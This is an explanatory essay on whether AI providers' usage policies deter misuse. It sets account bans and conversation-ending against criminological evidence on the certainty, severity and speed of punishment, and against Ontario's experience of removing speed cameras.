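# Can acceptable use policies deter misuse of frontier AI models?

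## What a usage policy for an AI model is, and what deterrence means

An acceptable use policy, or usage policy, is the part of an AI provider's contract that states what people may and may not do with its model. Libraries, schools, employers and websites had such policies for their own computers and services before AI providers did. Providers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems available, forbid uses such as writing malware, running scams and planning violence. A provider that finds a violation can warn the user, restrict the account or close it. Closing an account stops one offender, at least for a while. Deterrence means that the prospect of losing an account discourages people from misusing the model, and a provider can close many accounts without learning whether this happens.

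### What the policies contain and whom they bind

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and sorted their prohibitions into 127 categories. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.) The most common prohibitions were on misinformation and harassment, each named in 26 of the 30 policies. Child sexual abuse and other harm to children appeared in 21 and weapons in only seven, which led Klyman to suggest that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to likely harm. All 30 developers also forbade unlawful content in general, so the gaps matter less than they seem to. To protect the developer's business, 22 policies forbade training other models on the outputs or building a competing service. Misuse, in the narrower sense that matters for deterrence,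 is use that a provider forbids because it harms other people.

A long list of prohibitions does not indicate a strong threat of enforcement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 69 prohibited uses at the time, OpenAI had 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run where the developer cannot monitor them, listed more prohibitions on average (24.5) than developers who kept their models on their own servers (20). One of Klyman's explanations is that open developers often cannot enforce their rules against individuals, so adding a prohibition has little downside for them.

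Developers make the rules binding by writing them into their terms of service or, for open-weight models, into a licence. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a person accepts the contract, including the usage policy, just by using the service. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people using the company's own apps, developers who build on the model, customers who reach it through a cloud provider, and the end users of other companies' products. Somebody chatting with a shop's customer service bot may therefore have to follow a policy they have had no reason to read. Users are also responsible for what their AI agents do through browsers and other tools. However, Anthropic may tailor the restrictions for certain governments, and OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case.

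Both companies revised their rules in the autumn of 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of its changes clarify existing rules. For example, a new section on deceptive campaigns combines prohibitions previously spread across several headings. Anthropic added it after catching state media outlets and commercial firms using Claude to run networks of fake accounts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid fraud, weapons development, malicious hacking, "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards, among other things.

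OpenAI's changelog, which goes back to 2021, also records a shift from approving applications in advance to monitoring them. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications. The company then dropped the wait, and about two weeks later it dropped registration too and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations. This made enforcement more dependent on deterrence, because developers who would have been stopped by advance approval could now decide whether to risk breaking the rules. OpenAI has since brought back some advance approval, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses and for intermediaries that resell access to its models.

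A sanction is any penalty that a provider imposes for a violation. The sanctions in Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) were a warning, an adjustment of the user's safety settings, and suspension. Today Anthropic may warn users, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Its help pages list repeated violations as one ground for a ban, and Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold. OpenAI threatens loss of access or "other penalties". Both companies let users appeal.

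The policies less often mention sanctions that go beyond the user's account. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to "relevant authorities", and OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Neither company promises in its usage policy to refer other kinds of misuse to the police. A provider could in principle sue a user for breach of contract, but neither company lists lawsuits among its sanctions, and it is uncertain whether a court would enforce the terms.

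### Threat, removal and prevention

A provider with a usage policy can reduce misuse by threatening sanctions, by removing offenders, or by building the model so that it does not do what the policy forbids. Only the threat of sanctions is deterrence. Criminologists call removal incapacitation. A thief in prison cannot burgle houses, even if the threat of prison did not deter him. Technical prevention does not require an offender. Klyman describes the usual methods, which include filtering forbidden material out of the training data, training the model on human feedback until it refuses certain requests, and screening its outputs with a separate classifier. Klyman calls rules about what the model itself may do a "model behavior policy", and a provider can use one to build its rules for users into the model.

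If a person asks a model to copy a bank's login page for a phishing scam and the model refuses, the policy's threat of punishment has failed, because the person still asked. Training or a filter blocked the request, and would have blocked it even if the person had never heard of the policy. The refusal isn't a punishment either, since the person has lost perhaps a minute, and Anthropic states that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A refusal can still strengthen the threat if the person takes it as a sign that someone is watching and drops the plan because they now expect a ban.

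The provider may instead close the account. This is removal, and it works even on someone who has no fear of being banned, as long as they cannot get back in. Anthropic now forbids banned users to return through a new account, an existing one or someone else's, a rule that its 2023 policy lacked. A ban may also deter, if the banned person could easily open another account but decides against it, or if a friend hears about the ban and abandons a similar scheme. Ban totals do not measure this deterrence. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and apart from those banned by mistake, each belonged to someone whom the threat of a ban had not stopped.

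The remaining case is the person who considers asking for the phishing page but never does, because they don't want to lose their account. This is pure deterrence, but the provider can't distinguish this person in its records from the far larger number of people who never wanted a phishing page.

That makes low violation rates hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002% of conversations, or about five if that is a share of the whole sample. The rate could be that low because users fear a ban, because few are interested in election fraud, or because the detection method misses most violations.

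Lack of interest probably explains much of the compliance with usage policies. Klyman argues that most users are not bad actors and may follow a policy despite gaps in enforcement because they do not want the forbidden content. In a shorter post with the same title, Klyman adds that use restrictions can have "a dissuasive effect regardless of enforcement". For example, a marketing firm might read that fake reviews are forbidden and drop the idea because it prefers to follow the rules. The policy then does some good as guidance, but guidance works on people who are willing to take it, and someone who has already decided to defraud strangers is unlikely to be one of them.

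### A hard case: cruelty to the model

One of Anthropic's newest rules does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Since 12 November 2026 the company has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the rule applies only to extreme and repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or model testing. It is unclear whether breaking this rule is misuse, because that depends on whether a model can be harmed. Anthropic says it is "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models.

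*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the rule is enforced mainly through Claude's ability to end a conversation. The rule itself does not mention bans, as the article notes, but a ban remains possible because Anthropic's general power to warn users and suspend or terminate their access covers every prohibition in the policy. Anthropic introduced the ability to end conversations before the rule, first in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, mainly as part of its research on model welfare. It told the models to use it as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed. When Claude ends a conversation, the user can send no more messages in it, but can immediately start a new one, edit and retry earlier messages, and continue their other chats.

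As a punishment, ending the conversation is immediate but very mild, because it removes the user from one conversation and leaves them on the service. It most resembles technical prevention, and is unusually complete. If cruelty to a model does harm, the harm happens inside the conversation and stops when the conversation ends, whereas a refused scammer can take the same plan to another tool. Some users may also give up because a closed chat is no fun, which has more to do with lost reward than with fear. Only users who hold back because they expect to lose the thread, or worry about the ban that the general clause permits, are deterred in the proper sense. The same act by the provider can therefore prevent, remove or deter, depending on why the user stopped.

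### Kinds of deterrence

Criminologists distinguish several ways a threat can work. One is general deterrence, in which people refrain because they know violators can be punished, though they have not been punished themselves. The clearest candidates among AI users are safety researchers, whom nobody wants to stop. They test models by trying to make them misbehave, which can violate the policy and lead them to lose their accounts. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour from such sanctions. The letter suggests that the threat worries people who need their accounts and mean no harm, but it is weak evidence about how fraudsters respond.

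Specific deterrence means that a person who has been sanctioned refrains from repeating the offence. A warning that leaves the account open tests this fairly cleanly, because the user can still violate the policy and any change in behaviour is their own choice. Deterrence is harder to identify after a ban, because a person who does not come back may be afraid, may have failed to regain access, or may be using a different model under another name.

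Under restrictive deterrence, people keep violating the policy, but less often or on a smaller scale, to avoid getting caught. A scammer might send fewer requests or use the model only for the parts of a scam that look innocent. For customers who use Claude through its API, Anthropic bases its warnings on thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. A customer who learned roughly where a threshold was would have a reason to stay just below it. The result could be less harm, or the same harm made harder to detect. Anthropic forbids spreading malicious activity over several accounts, which is one obvious way to make it harder to detect.

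The strength of a threat depends on its certainty, severity and swiftness. Certainty is the probability that the provider detects a violation and sanctions it, so a provider that detects half of all violations and acts on half of those achieves a certainty of one in four. Severity is how much the sanction harms whoever receives it. A ban that would take up a casual user's afternoon may stop a company from offering its main product. Swiftness is how soon the sanction follows the violation. Claude can end a conversation within seconds, while an investigation into a fraud network may take weeks. Deterrence depends on the user's own estimate of all three, so an excellent detection system that nobody has heard of can remove many offenders without deterring anyone.

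### The argument in six premises

The claim that a usage policy deters misuse is a chain of assumptions about the person at the keyboard:

1. The user knows the rule.
2. The user expects the provider to notice a violation.
3. The user expects a sanction to follow.
4. The user would lose more from the sanction than they would gain from the misuse.
5. The user weighs such costs before acting.
6. The user cannot easily do the same thing elsewhere.

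Several of these are matters of degree. Users can know a rule without reading the policy. Anyone can guess that a provider forbids phishing, though fewer would guess that OpenAI forbids unsolicited safety testing. A provider may also notice a violation without punishing it, and users have had little information for judging how likely either is. Klyman reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. A low chance of punishment can still deter a calculating user if the loss is large enough, because the user weighs the gain against the loss multiplied by its probability.

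Still, a policy deters someone only if all six premises hold for that person. If each premise held for 80% of would-be violators, independently of the others, all six would hold for only about 26% of them. In fact the premises are not independent, and they tend to hold together for some users and fail together for others. A company that has built its product on Claude has lawyers who read the terms and a business to lose. Klyman expects usage policies to limit such legally cautious corporate users but to do little to change the average individual's behavior. Klyman also gives the example of a person in distress who turns to a model for help with self-harm. That person may know the rule but not be considering the consequences at all. A fraudster with spare accounts may expect the consequences to be trivial.

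A failed premise may therefore undermine the argument for some users but not for others. When users have an easy alternative, the threat of a ban can change their behavior without preventing harm. If someone drops a plan on Claude for fear of a ban and then carries it out on an open-weight model at home, they have responded to the threat as Anthropic hoped and Anthropic's records show less misuse, but the victim is no better off.

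## Certainty, severity and speed of punishment in the study of crime

Three of the six premises, those about detection, sanctions and losses, describe a calculation. Philosophers made the same assumptions about criminals long before anyone could test them. The criminologist Nagin quotes the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria in *Deterrence*. Beccaria wrote in the 1760s: "The certainty of punishment even if moderate will always make a stronger impression." He meant a stronger impression than a harsher punishment that the offender has some hope of escaping. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham agreed.

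Both men were reacting to the courts of their time. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* (Mendes, 2004) quotes the sociologist Ernest van den Haag, who pointed out that eighteenth-century penalties were extremely severe and haphazard, perhaps because they were so severe. If judges sentence thieves to death but the state seldom hangs them, the obvious reform is to make punishment more reliable. A provider whose bans are reliable but mild has the opposite problem, and Beccaria's advice may not help it.

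### Becker's calculating offender

The economist Gary Becker gave the theory its modern form in 1968. In Becker's model, a person commits a crime if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, which depends on the probability of conviction and the severity of the punishment. Mendes and McDonald give an example in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*. If the police arrest 40% of offenders, the courts convict half of those arrested, and each convicted offender serves ten years, someone considering the crime can expect to serve two years on average.

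A risk-neutral offender cares only about that average. Doubling the arrest rate would raise it to four years, and so would doubling the sentence, so the two changes should deter equally. The economist Gordon Tullock therefore thought that which of the two matters more was "not a very important question". A one-in-100 chance of a year in prison has the same expected sentence as a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years. On this view, a government could employ fewer detectives and lengthen sentences to match without losing any deterrence.

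Whether certainty or severity deters someone more depends on their attitude to risk. If a person faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, doubling either the chance or the fine raises the average loss from $100 to $200. A risk-averse person dreads losing $2,000 more than twice as much as losing $1,000, so doubling the fine deters them more. Someone who enjoys risk would rather gamble on the bigger fine, so doubling the chance deters them more. According to Mendes, Becker added risk preferences to explain why many people with judicial experience believed that offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. Later researchers who found larger effects for certainty took this as a sign that criminals like risk. Mendes suspects that the difference comes from the statistical models instead.

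Impatience is another reason for certainty to deter more than severity, at least when the punishment is prison. Suppose a person cares about each future year 10% less than the year before it. Doubling a ten-year sentence then makes it only about 35% worse for that person, because the added years are a decade away, while doubling the chance of the original sentence doubles the expected harm. If the person cares about each year half as much as the year before it, the second decade makes the sentence only about 0.1% worse.

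People who are arrested can also lose their jobs or the respect of their families, whatever their sentence. Nagin notes that such informal penalties may far exceed the legal ones. A higher chance of arrest makes all these informal penalties more likely, but a longer sentence does not change most of them. So certainty may matter more than severity for several reasons, which would have different implications for a sanction that nobody else hears about.

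### What police do and what long sentences do

Early tests of the theory compared crime and punishment across American states. Nagin regards the studies from the 1960s and 1970s as seriously flawed. They mixed deterrence with incapacitation, and they could not separate cause from effect. For example, a crime wave can overwhelm the courts and make punishment rarer.

Better evidence comes from sudden changes in policing unrelated to the crime rate. In September 1944 the German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which depends less on visible street policing, was less affected. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok studied crime in Washington in 2002 and 2003, when the terror alert level rose to "high" four times for reasons unrelated to local crime. Police presence around the National Mall reportedly increased by about half during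 those alerts, and crime there fell.

In an experiment, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly chose some crime "hot spots" to receive about twice as much patrolling as others, and crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin cites a review of nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, seven of which found significant reductions. The evaluators found no material displacement of crime to the surrounding streets, and in some cases crime fell there too.

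*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviewed two decades of economic research and likewise found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good opportunities for legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. In a separate study of American cities between 1960 and 2010, Chalfin and McCrary estimated an elasticity of about −0.5, meaning that 10% more police reduces crime by about 5% when each crime is weighted by its cost. The effect was larger for violent crime than for property crime. Other estimates range from roughly −0.1 to −1. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) found that each additional officer prevents about 0.1 homicides, but that larger forces also make more arrests for minor offences, which fall disproportionately on Black Americans.

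The evidence on severity is weaker. One of the strongest studies concerns California's "three strikes" law of 1994. After two convictions for serious or violent felonies, known as strikes, any further felony could bring a sentence of 25 years to life. Eric Helland and Tabarrok compared former prisoners who had two strikes with others who had also been tried twice for such felonies but were convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. Whether a person had one strike or two depended partly on luck, such as the quality of the witnesses or the mood of the prosecutor. Both groups were free, so incapacitation could not explain any difference in their behaviour.

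The people with two strikes had about 20% fewer arrests according to Nagin, and about 15% fewer a year according to *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, Roodman's (2017) review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The law roughly quadrupled the expected prison term, from about five years to 22, so this was a modest response, with an elasticity of only about −0.12. Helland and Tabarrok found no such difference between similar groups in Illinois and New York, which had no comparable law. This supports the view that the law caused the difference.

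Roodman obtained the original data and became more doubtful. The people with two strikes had 7.6 earlier arrests on average, against 8.5 in the comparison group, so they may already have been less inclined to crime. The reduction was also concentrated in drug offences, where arrests were 31% lower. The difference was 0.3% for the major violent and property crimes in the FBI's statistics, although the margin of error was wide enough to hide a real effect in either direction.

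Severity seems to have mattered more in Italy. In 2006 the government released about 22,000 prisoners early and warned them that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would also serve the rest of the old sentence. Each additional month left on the old sentence reduced the chance of a return to prison by 0.16 percentage points, from a base of about 11.5%. Francesco Drago and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −0.74, six times the Californian figure. People with more time left on their sentences had also spent less time in prison, which may explain part of the result. Roodman's best guess is that deterrence explains much of it, and that the threat worked unusually well because it was personal. A legislature that lengthens sentences for a whole class of crimes does not tell each potential offender what he personally stands to lose.

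### The certainty of apprehension

Nagin has narrowed the popular rule that certainty of punishment deters crime and severity does not, for which his 2013 review of the field is the usual source. Certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities that the police catch the offender, a prosecutor brings charges, a court convicts, and the judge imposes a given sanction. Almost all of the evidence concerns the first of these, the chance of apprehension. More police on the street may deter burglars, but that does not show that sending a larger share of arrested burglars to prison would.

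In a study Nagin relies on, Randi Hjalmarsson looked at young American men reaching the age at which adult courts take over from juvenile ones. Their own estimates of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but Hjalmarsson found no convincing change in how much crime they reported committing. David Lee and Justin McCrary likewise found almost no drop in offending at 18 in Florida's records. The null results might also reflect the offenders' age, since teenagers often don't plan ahead.

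Nagin also distinguishes police who act as "sentinels", deterring crime by being present, from police who catch offenders afterwards. This distinction matters for any organisation that investigates offences after the fact. Nagin considers the sentinel role, which includes patrols at hot spots, the main source of deterrence from policing, and finds only limited evidence that arrests after the event deter anyone. Studies of rapid response to emergency calls found no improvement in catching offenders, perhaps because most people call well after the crime. Better investigations probably do not raise the risk of arrest much either. The strong evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime is therefore mostly evidence about visible guardians who are present when someone is tempted to offend.

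### The objection that severity multiplies certainty

Popular versions of the rule go further than Nagin does. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers from the US National Institute of Justice, states in an explanatory passage that the certainty of being caught deters people and the fear of punishment does not. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because shoplifting would presumably increase if the police caught every shoplifter and released them all without punishment.

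Van den Haag wrote in 1975 that "neither certainty nor severity of punishment can substitute for the other", a passage that Mendes and McDonald quote. Becker's model multiplies the two, so the expected punishment is zero if either is zero. Mendes and McDonald argue that many researchers missed the effect of severity because their statistical models added it to certainty as a separate influence. In such models, an extra year in prison deters equally whether the chance of arrest is 1% or 90%.

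Mendes and McDonald collected 39 analyses from 33 published studies. The analyses that added certainty and severity almost never found an effect of severity, but 15 of the 24 that multiplied them found one. They also reanalysed data on robbery, burglary and larceny in about 30 American states in 1970. When they combined arrests, convictions and time served into a single expected sentence, states with higher expected sentences had less of all three crimes. In a model with a separate weight for each component, longer sentences were associated with less robbery and burglary, but not with less larceny.

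The reasoning is good, but the data supporting it are poor. The comparison across states can't separate deterrence from incapacitation, or show whether punishment affects crime or crime affects punishment. These flaws led Nagin to set aside the older studies. The combined measure is also weak evidence about severity in particular, because its effect could come entirely from differences in the chance of conviction. And the test is partly circular, because the paper chooses the multiplicative model on the grounds that the theory requires it, then counts the model's better results as support for the theory.

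A small experiment in New Jersey provides a cleaner test. Weisburd and two colleagues studied 198 people on probation who owed fines and other court-ordered payments and could afford to pay. Nonpayment is easy to detect because the court records who has paid, but probation officers had seldom acted on it. The researchers randomly assigned some of the debtors to receive a formal notice of violation that threatened them with jail. Among those who received only the notice, 39% eventually paid in full, compared with 13% of those on probation as usual. A third group received the notice, compulsory community service and help finding work, and 34% of them paid.

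Everybody in this experiment was close to certain to be detected, but the prospect of a consequence varied. Payment in full tripled when a consequence was threatened, so van den Haag was right that detection without a sanction deters little. But the threat was a short spell in jail, and adding community service to it made no measurable difference. Nagin reconciles this with the Californian evidence by suggesting that severity has diminishing returns, so that introducing a short, unpleasant sanction changes behaviour a good deal but lengthening an already long sentence changes it very little.

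### Swift punishment in Hawaii and elsewhere

Speed is the least studied of the three. Nagin notes that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because people always gain by delaying a fine but may sensibly want to get an unpleasant experience over with. The case for speed assumes that many offenders are impulsive. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, argue that crime attracts reckless people, who respond better to a mild punishment that is immediate and likely than to a severe one that is delayed and uncertain.

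Judge Steven Alm started the HOPE programme in Hawaii in 2004. He had been receiving reports on probationers who had failed or missed as many as ten drug tests before anybody told the court. The tests were scheduled well in advance, so a person could pass by staying off the drug for three days, yet a fifth of the results were positive. Under HOPE, a judge first warned probationers that every violation would have a consequence. They then had to call a hotline each morning to learn whether they would be tested that day. Those who failed went before a judge, usually within 72 hours, and then to jail for a few days.

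A randomised trial assigned 330 probationers to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. Bulman reports the one-year results in *Hawaii HOPE*. HOPE participants failed 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% for the control group, and 21% had a new arrest, compared with 47%. They also received about half as many days in jail or prison, although the programme was much quicker to jail them. The advantage in arrests shrank over time, partly because about a third of the control group eventually joined HOPE.

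The US Department of Justice then paid for trials in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, report that the four sites enrolled just over 1,500 people and followed the model well, yet arrests were largely similar under HOPE and ordinary probation. A separate trial in Delaware was also disappointing. Roodman collected the figures:

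| Trial | Follow-up | Arrested, HOPE-style probation | Arrested, ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 12 months | 21% | 47% |
| Hawaii | 76 months | 42% | 47% |
| Four mainland sites | 650 days | 40% | 44% |
| Delaware | 18 months | 53% | 56% |

The Hawaiian control group had the same arrest rate after one year as after six. This is hard to believe unless the two follow-ups counted arrests differently, so the famous one-year result should be treated with some caution. On the mainland, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance, and new convictions were slightly more common under HOPE.

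In the Marron Institute's *Experimental Findings on HOPE Probation*, a defender of the approach blames the design of the replications. The mainland courts had to follow a rigid formula and jailed people for an average of more than ten days per violation, while Hawaii now uses two days for most violations. Researchers also started measuring on the first day, before the threat had become credible. Alm himself defends HOPE by saying that it offered treatment and support as well as sanctions. If so, its success in Hawaii is weaker evidence for deterrence than it first appeared.

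The critics' stronger objection is about what the trials measured. The programme made punishment much more certain for a missed appointment or a failed drug test, but it did not make the police any more likely to solve a burglary. Lattimore and colleagues did not report drug use, so mainland probationers may have complied better with the monitored rules while committing as many other crimes as before. Even if so, fear of punishment did not spread to behaviour that the courts did not watch closely.

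None of these trials isolates the effect of speed, since HOPE made punishment faster, more certain and milder at once. On severity, Hawken and Kleiman report that judges in Hawaii at first imposed jail terms of different lengths for a first violation, and that longer terms were no more effective than shorter ones in reducing drug use.

### From prison sentences to account bans

An AI provider can punish the violations it detects more easily than a criminal court can. It needs no prosecutor or jury to close an account, so it can sanction nearly every violation it finds if it chooses to. The certainty of punishment then depends mainly on the chance of detection, which is also the part of certainty for which the evidence from studies of crime is strongest. A provider should probably spend its deterrence budget on detection first, provided that a ban leaves the user worse off.

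The condition matters because the studies that found little effect of severity were mostly about long prison terms. They do not show that increasing a trivial sanction is useless. If a banned user can return in ten minutes with a new email address, the sanction is close to zero, and the New Jersey experiment suggests that a modest increase in severity could matter most at that level.

The police studies also apply better to some kinds of misuse than to others. They mainly cover street crime and visible officers, and fraud in occupied Denmark rose less than robbery when the police disappeared. A provider that reviews conversations days later and quietly closes accounts is more like a detective than a patrol officer. A warning that appears while the user is typing is closer to what the hot-spot experiments tested.

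Probation may be the nearest equivalent to an account with an AI provider. Roodman observes that swift and certain punishment worked in New Jersey and Hawaii, where violations were easy to detect and people kept their freedom only as long as they complied. A user's access is also conditional, and the provider can inspect what passes through its servers. But a court knows who its probationers are and can issue a warrant for one who misses a drug test, while a banned user who returns under another name starts with a clean record. For that user, better detection may only shorten the time each account lasts.

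## Traffic law as a test of detection against penalties

Traffic law allows a clearer comparison of detection and penalties than most crime does. Speeding is common and mostly minor. In *Oppdagelsesrisiko for trafikkforseelser*, a study of how often Norwegian drivers get caught, Elvik (2024) estimates that nearly 40% of traffic in Norway exceeds the speed limit. These drivers are mostly ordinary people who could lose their licence, so they probably resemble the average AI user more than burglars do.

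Researchers can also measure speeding without relying on the police, because sensors in the road record every passing vehicle, whether or not the driver gets a ticket. Burglary statistics, by contrast, depend partly on what the police record, so hiring more officers can change the statistics without changing the number of burglaries. AI providers have a worse version of this problem, because they learn about most misuse from the same systems they use to enforce their rules.

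Finally, governments often change the penalty and the chance of detection separately. For example, a legislature can double a fine without hiring more officers, or a city can install a camera and keep the fine the same.

### The Ontario camera ban

A 2017 law allowed Ontario cities to use speed cameras in school zones and other designated safety zones. Toronto began with 50 mobile cameras in January 2020 and had 150 by early 2025. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) and Toronto Metropolitan University studied 250 school zones where the city used cameras between July 2020 and December 2022. SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones* reports that, while a camera was present, the number of speeding vehicles fell by 45% and the number travelling at least 20 km/h over the limit fell by 88%.

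The study overlapped with the pandemic, when school closures and lockdowns changed traffic. But a general change in traffic would not easily explain why speeding returned to its earlier level once the cameras were gone.

Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called speed cameras a "cash grab", and the province banned them from 14 November 2025. In *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*, the Government of Ontario objected that cameras "do not stop speeding at the moment it occurs", because drivers received their tickets weeks later. It also noted that the city of Vaughan had issued 30,000 camera tickets in three weeks.

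Drivers slowed down for the cameras even though the punishment was not swift, so the first objection is wrong that only swift punishment deters. A camera on a busy road can produce thousands of tickets while most drivers slow down, so the second objection is wrong to treat tickets as a sign of failure. Tickets go to the drivers whom the cameras did not deter, just as ban totals include the users whom a policy did not deter.

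Ottawa has the most detailed record of what happened over time. Global News reported the findings of city staff in April 2026, which covered six of the eight original camera sites because technical problems had made data from the other two unavailable:

| Time of measurement | Drivers obeying the limit | Drivers speeding by a wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cameras | 16% | 14% |
| After four years of cameras | 87% | 0.3% |
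| One week after the ban | 62% | 2.2% |
| Twelve weeks after the ban | 41% | 4.5% |

Drivers' compliance with speed limits rose slowly under Ottawa's photo radar and fell quickly once the cameras were shut down. According to city data quoted in CTV News' *Ottawa's photo radar cameras have shut down*, compliance rose from 16% to 57% in a year and reached 81% after three years, then fell by 25 percentage points in the first week without cameras. Drivers may have needed to get tickets, or have friends who got them, to learn that the cameras were a real threat, whereas everyone could learn about the camera ban at once from the news.

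Toronto measured speeds at 104 sites that used to have automated speed enforcement (ASE) cameras. The City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026) reports that the share of vehicles going at least 16 km/h over the limit rose from 0.6% to 2.9%. The share obeying the limit fell from about 80% to 56%, but most of the additional speeders exceeded it by no more than 10 km/h. Speeds increased at 101 of the 104 sites, according to CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026).

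Global News' *Group blames speed camera removal for 560% increase in speeding* (2026) reports larger figures, but only for one street, Parkside Drive. Light-up speed signs recorded the increase, and a local group publicised it. A street with its own road safety campaign is unlikely to be typical, so the citywide figures are more informative.

The fines do not seem to have changed when the province withdrew the cities' authority to operate cameras. Toronto's report mentions no change in the penalties for speeding, which the police could still impose. The punishment for an individual driver may even have become harsher, because camera tickets in Ontario went to the vehicle's owner and carried no demerit points, while a police officer who stops a speeding driver can issue a ticket that carries them. So speeding increased as the chance of being penalized fell, while the penalties stayed the same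 or became slightly harsher.

Neither city compared its camera sites with similar streets that had never had cameras, so speeding could have been rising everywhere. But a gradual trend would not produce a drop of 25 points in a week. The province also ordered larger warning signs for school zones, which Ottawa was still installing when its staff reported, and Ottawa expected more police on the roads. If these measures had any effect, they probably hid part of the increase in speeding.

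The cameras may also have worked partly as reminders. A driver who sees a camera may notice that they are near a school and slow down without thinking about a fine. The Ontario data cannot separate this effect from fear of a fine. But if reminders worked without a penalty, ordinary road signs should have worked too, and only 16% of drivers at the Ottawa sites obeyed the limit before the cameras arrived.

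It is too early to know whether the ban has led to more deaths. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions between December 2025 and May 2026. CP24 compared the number of deaths with the same months in the previous three years, when fewer people died. The city's report includes a fourth year, 2021–22, when the cameras were running and Toronto also had 25 fatal collisions, with 27 deaths. Only two of the recent collisions happened within 100 metres of a former camera site.

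The province prefers to replace speed cameras with speed bumps. Ontario's transport minister, Prabmeet Sarkaria, told reporters that where there is a speed bump, "you will not be able to speed". This is a reasonable argument for technical prevention over deterrence, since speed bumps work on drivers who do not care about fines. However, they also slow ambulances and buses, which cameras do not. In November 2026, Marano reported in *Former Ottawa police chief pitching return of speed cameras* that Charles Bordeleau was suggesting new rules under which the province might allow cameras again.

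### Raising fines

In Becker's model, the certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable for a risk-neutral offender. If that were true of drivers, higher fines should reduce speeding about as well as cameras do. Elvik's meta-analysis, *Association between increase in fixed penalties and road safety outcomes* (2016), combined nine studies of how violations changed after governments raised traffic fines. The effects were small and did not grow steadily with the size of the increase. Goldenbeld's *Increasing traffic fines* reports that, in this analysis, increases of up to 50% had no effect, increases of 50% to 100% were associated with 15% fewer violations, and larger increases were associated with 4% more.

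No simple theory of deterrence predicts that pattern. It may be noise, since there are only nine studies. Governments may also raise fines most steeply where speeding is already getting worse, or police officers may write fewer tickets when they consider the fine excessive, which would make punishment less certain as it became more severe. Most of the studies controlled poorly for such influences. Goldenbeld adds that they mostly covered heavily policed places and the period right after the increase, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere and later.

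In Norway, Elvik and Christensen (2004) found that higher fines did not appear to improve compliance with speed limits, except in places with speed cameras. This is what one would expect if deterrence depends on the size of a fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If a fine rises from $200 to $300, the expected loss from speeding rises by one cent for a driver who thinks the chance of a ticket on a given trip is one in 10,000, but by $100 for a driver who is sure a camera will catch them.

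Other Dutch and international estimates fit the same explanation. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, reports that a 1% increase in speeding fines reduced speeding by about 0.23% on Dutch roads with section control, where cameras measure each vehicle's average speed between two points. Speeding there is almost certain to be detected. Studies of red-light running in Israel and the United States estimated a similar reduction of 0.2%, also mostly on roads that the police usually watched.

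Elvik's newer work complicates the case for detection. It compares yearly changes in speeding in Norway from 2006 to 2022 with yearly changes in the risk of a ticket and the size of the fine. The size of the fine had no detectable effect. The risk of a ticket had a weak effect, with an elasticity of about −0.10, so doubling the risk would reduce speeding by only about 7%. To cut speeding by a quarter and meet a national target, Norway would need about 15 times as much detection, which Elvik considers unrealistic.

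Even the small effect may be an overestimate. Elvik calculates the risk of detection by dividing the number of tickets by the number of kilometres that people drive over the limit. If people speed less for some other reason, the calculated risk rises even though the police have done nothing new, and the higher risk appears to have reduced speeding.

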